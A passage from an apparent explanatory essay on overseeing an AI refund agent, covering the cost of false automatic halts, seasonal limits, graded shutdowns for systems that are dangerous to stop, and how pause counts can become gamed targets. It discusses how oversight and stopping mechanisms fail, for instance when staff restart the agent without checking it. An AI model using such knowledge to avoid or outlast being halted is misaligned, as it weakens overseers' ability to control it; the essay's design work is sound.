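Twelve false halts would cost about $6,000, which would be worth it if the limit prevented one $24,500 fault every four years. But real refund totals peak at times such as after Christmas, so the limit has to vary with the season. Each extra measure also adds false halts. Ten measures, each with a limit at three standard deviations, would produce about 118 a year, and staff might begin restarting the agent without checking it.

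The shop should therefore use few automatic limits, and prefer those that normal business can't trigger, such as one that halts the agent when a refund exceeds the original payment. It should also count automatic halts separately from the overseers' own, so that the overseers don't appear to stop the agent more often than they do.

### When a pause is dangerous

The refund agent is easy to pause because a late refund does little harm. An AI system that controls a chemical process or drives a car may be much harder to stop safely. The risk of harm from stopping also raises the stopping threshold, which reaches 50% if an abrupt halt does as much damage as failing to stop a real problem.

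For such systems, designers should plan a less drastic response in advance. The system might slow down, hand control to a person or shut down in a fixed sequence. Any overseer could start the mildest response, but only a qualified operator could order a full shutdown, as in California's refineries. The time limit for an answer then matters even more, because the system keeps running while the overseer waits.

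### When the number becomes a target

A manager who learns that 78 needless pauses are normal may demand 78, or reward a team that makes fewer. Overseers could reach 78 by pausing the agent at quiet times, or stay below it by ignoring weak evidence. Mitchell and colleagues warn that any measure of oversight can lose its value in this way, and that employers can use the data for workplace surveillance.

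It is safer to use the expected number of needless pauses as a prompt for questions. If the team makes only five in a quarter, managers should first check how many planted faults it caught and how quickly somebody answered its calls, because the agent may have improved or the overseers may have given up on getting an answer.

Even a target for quick answers could backfire, because a duty manager could meet it by restarting the agent without asking what the overseer had seen. Group leaders at NUMMI reportedly did something similar when they pulled the cord a second time. The quarterly review should also include the duty manager's decisions.
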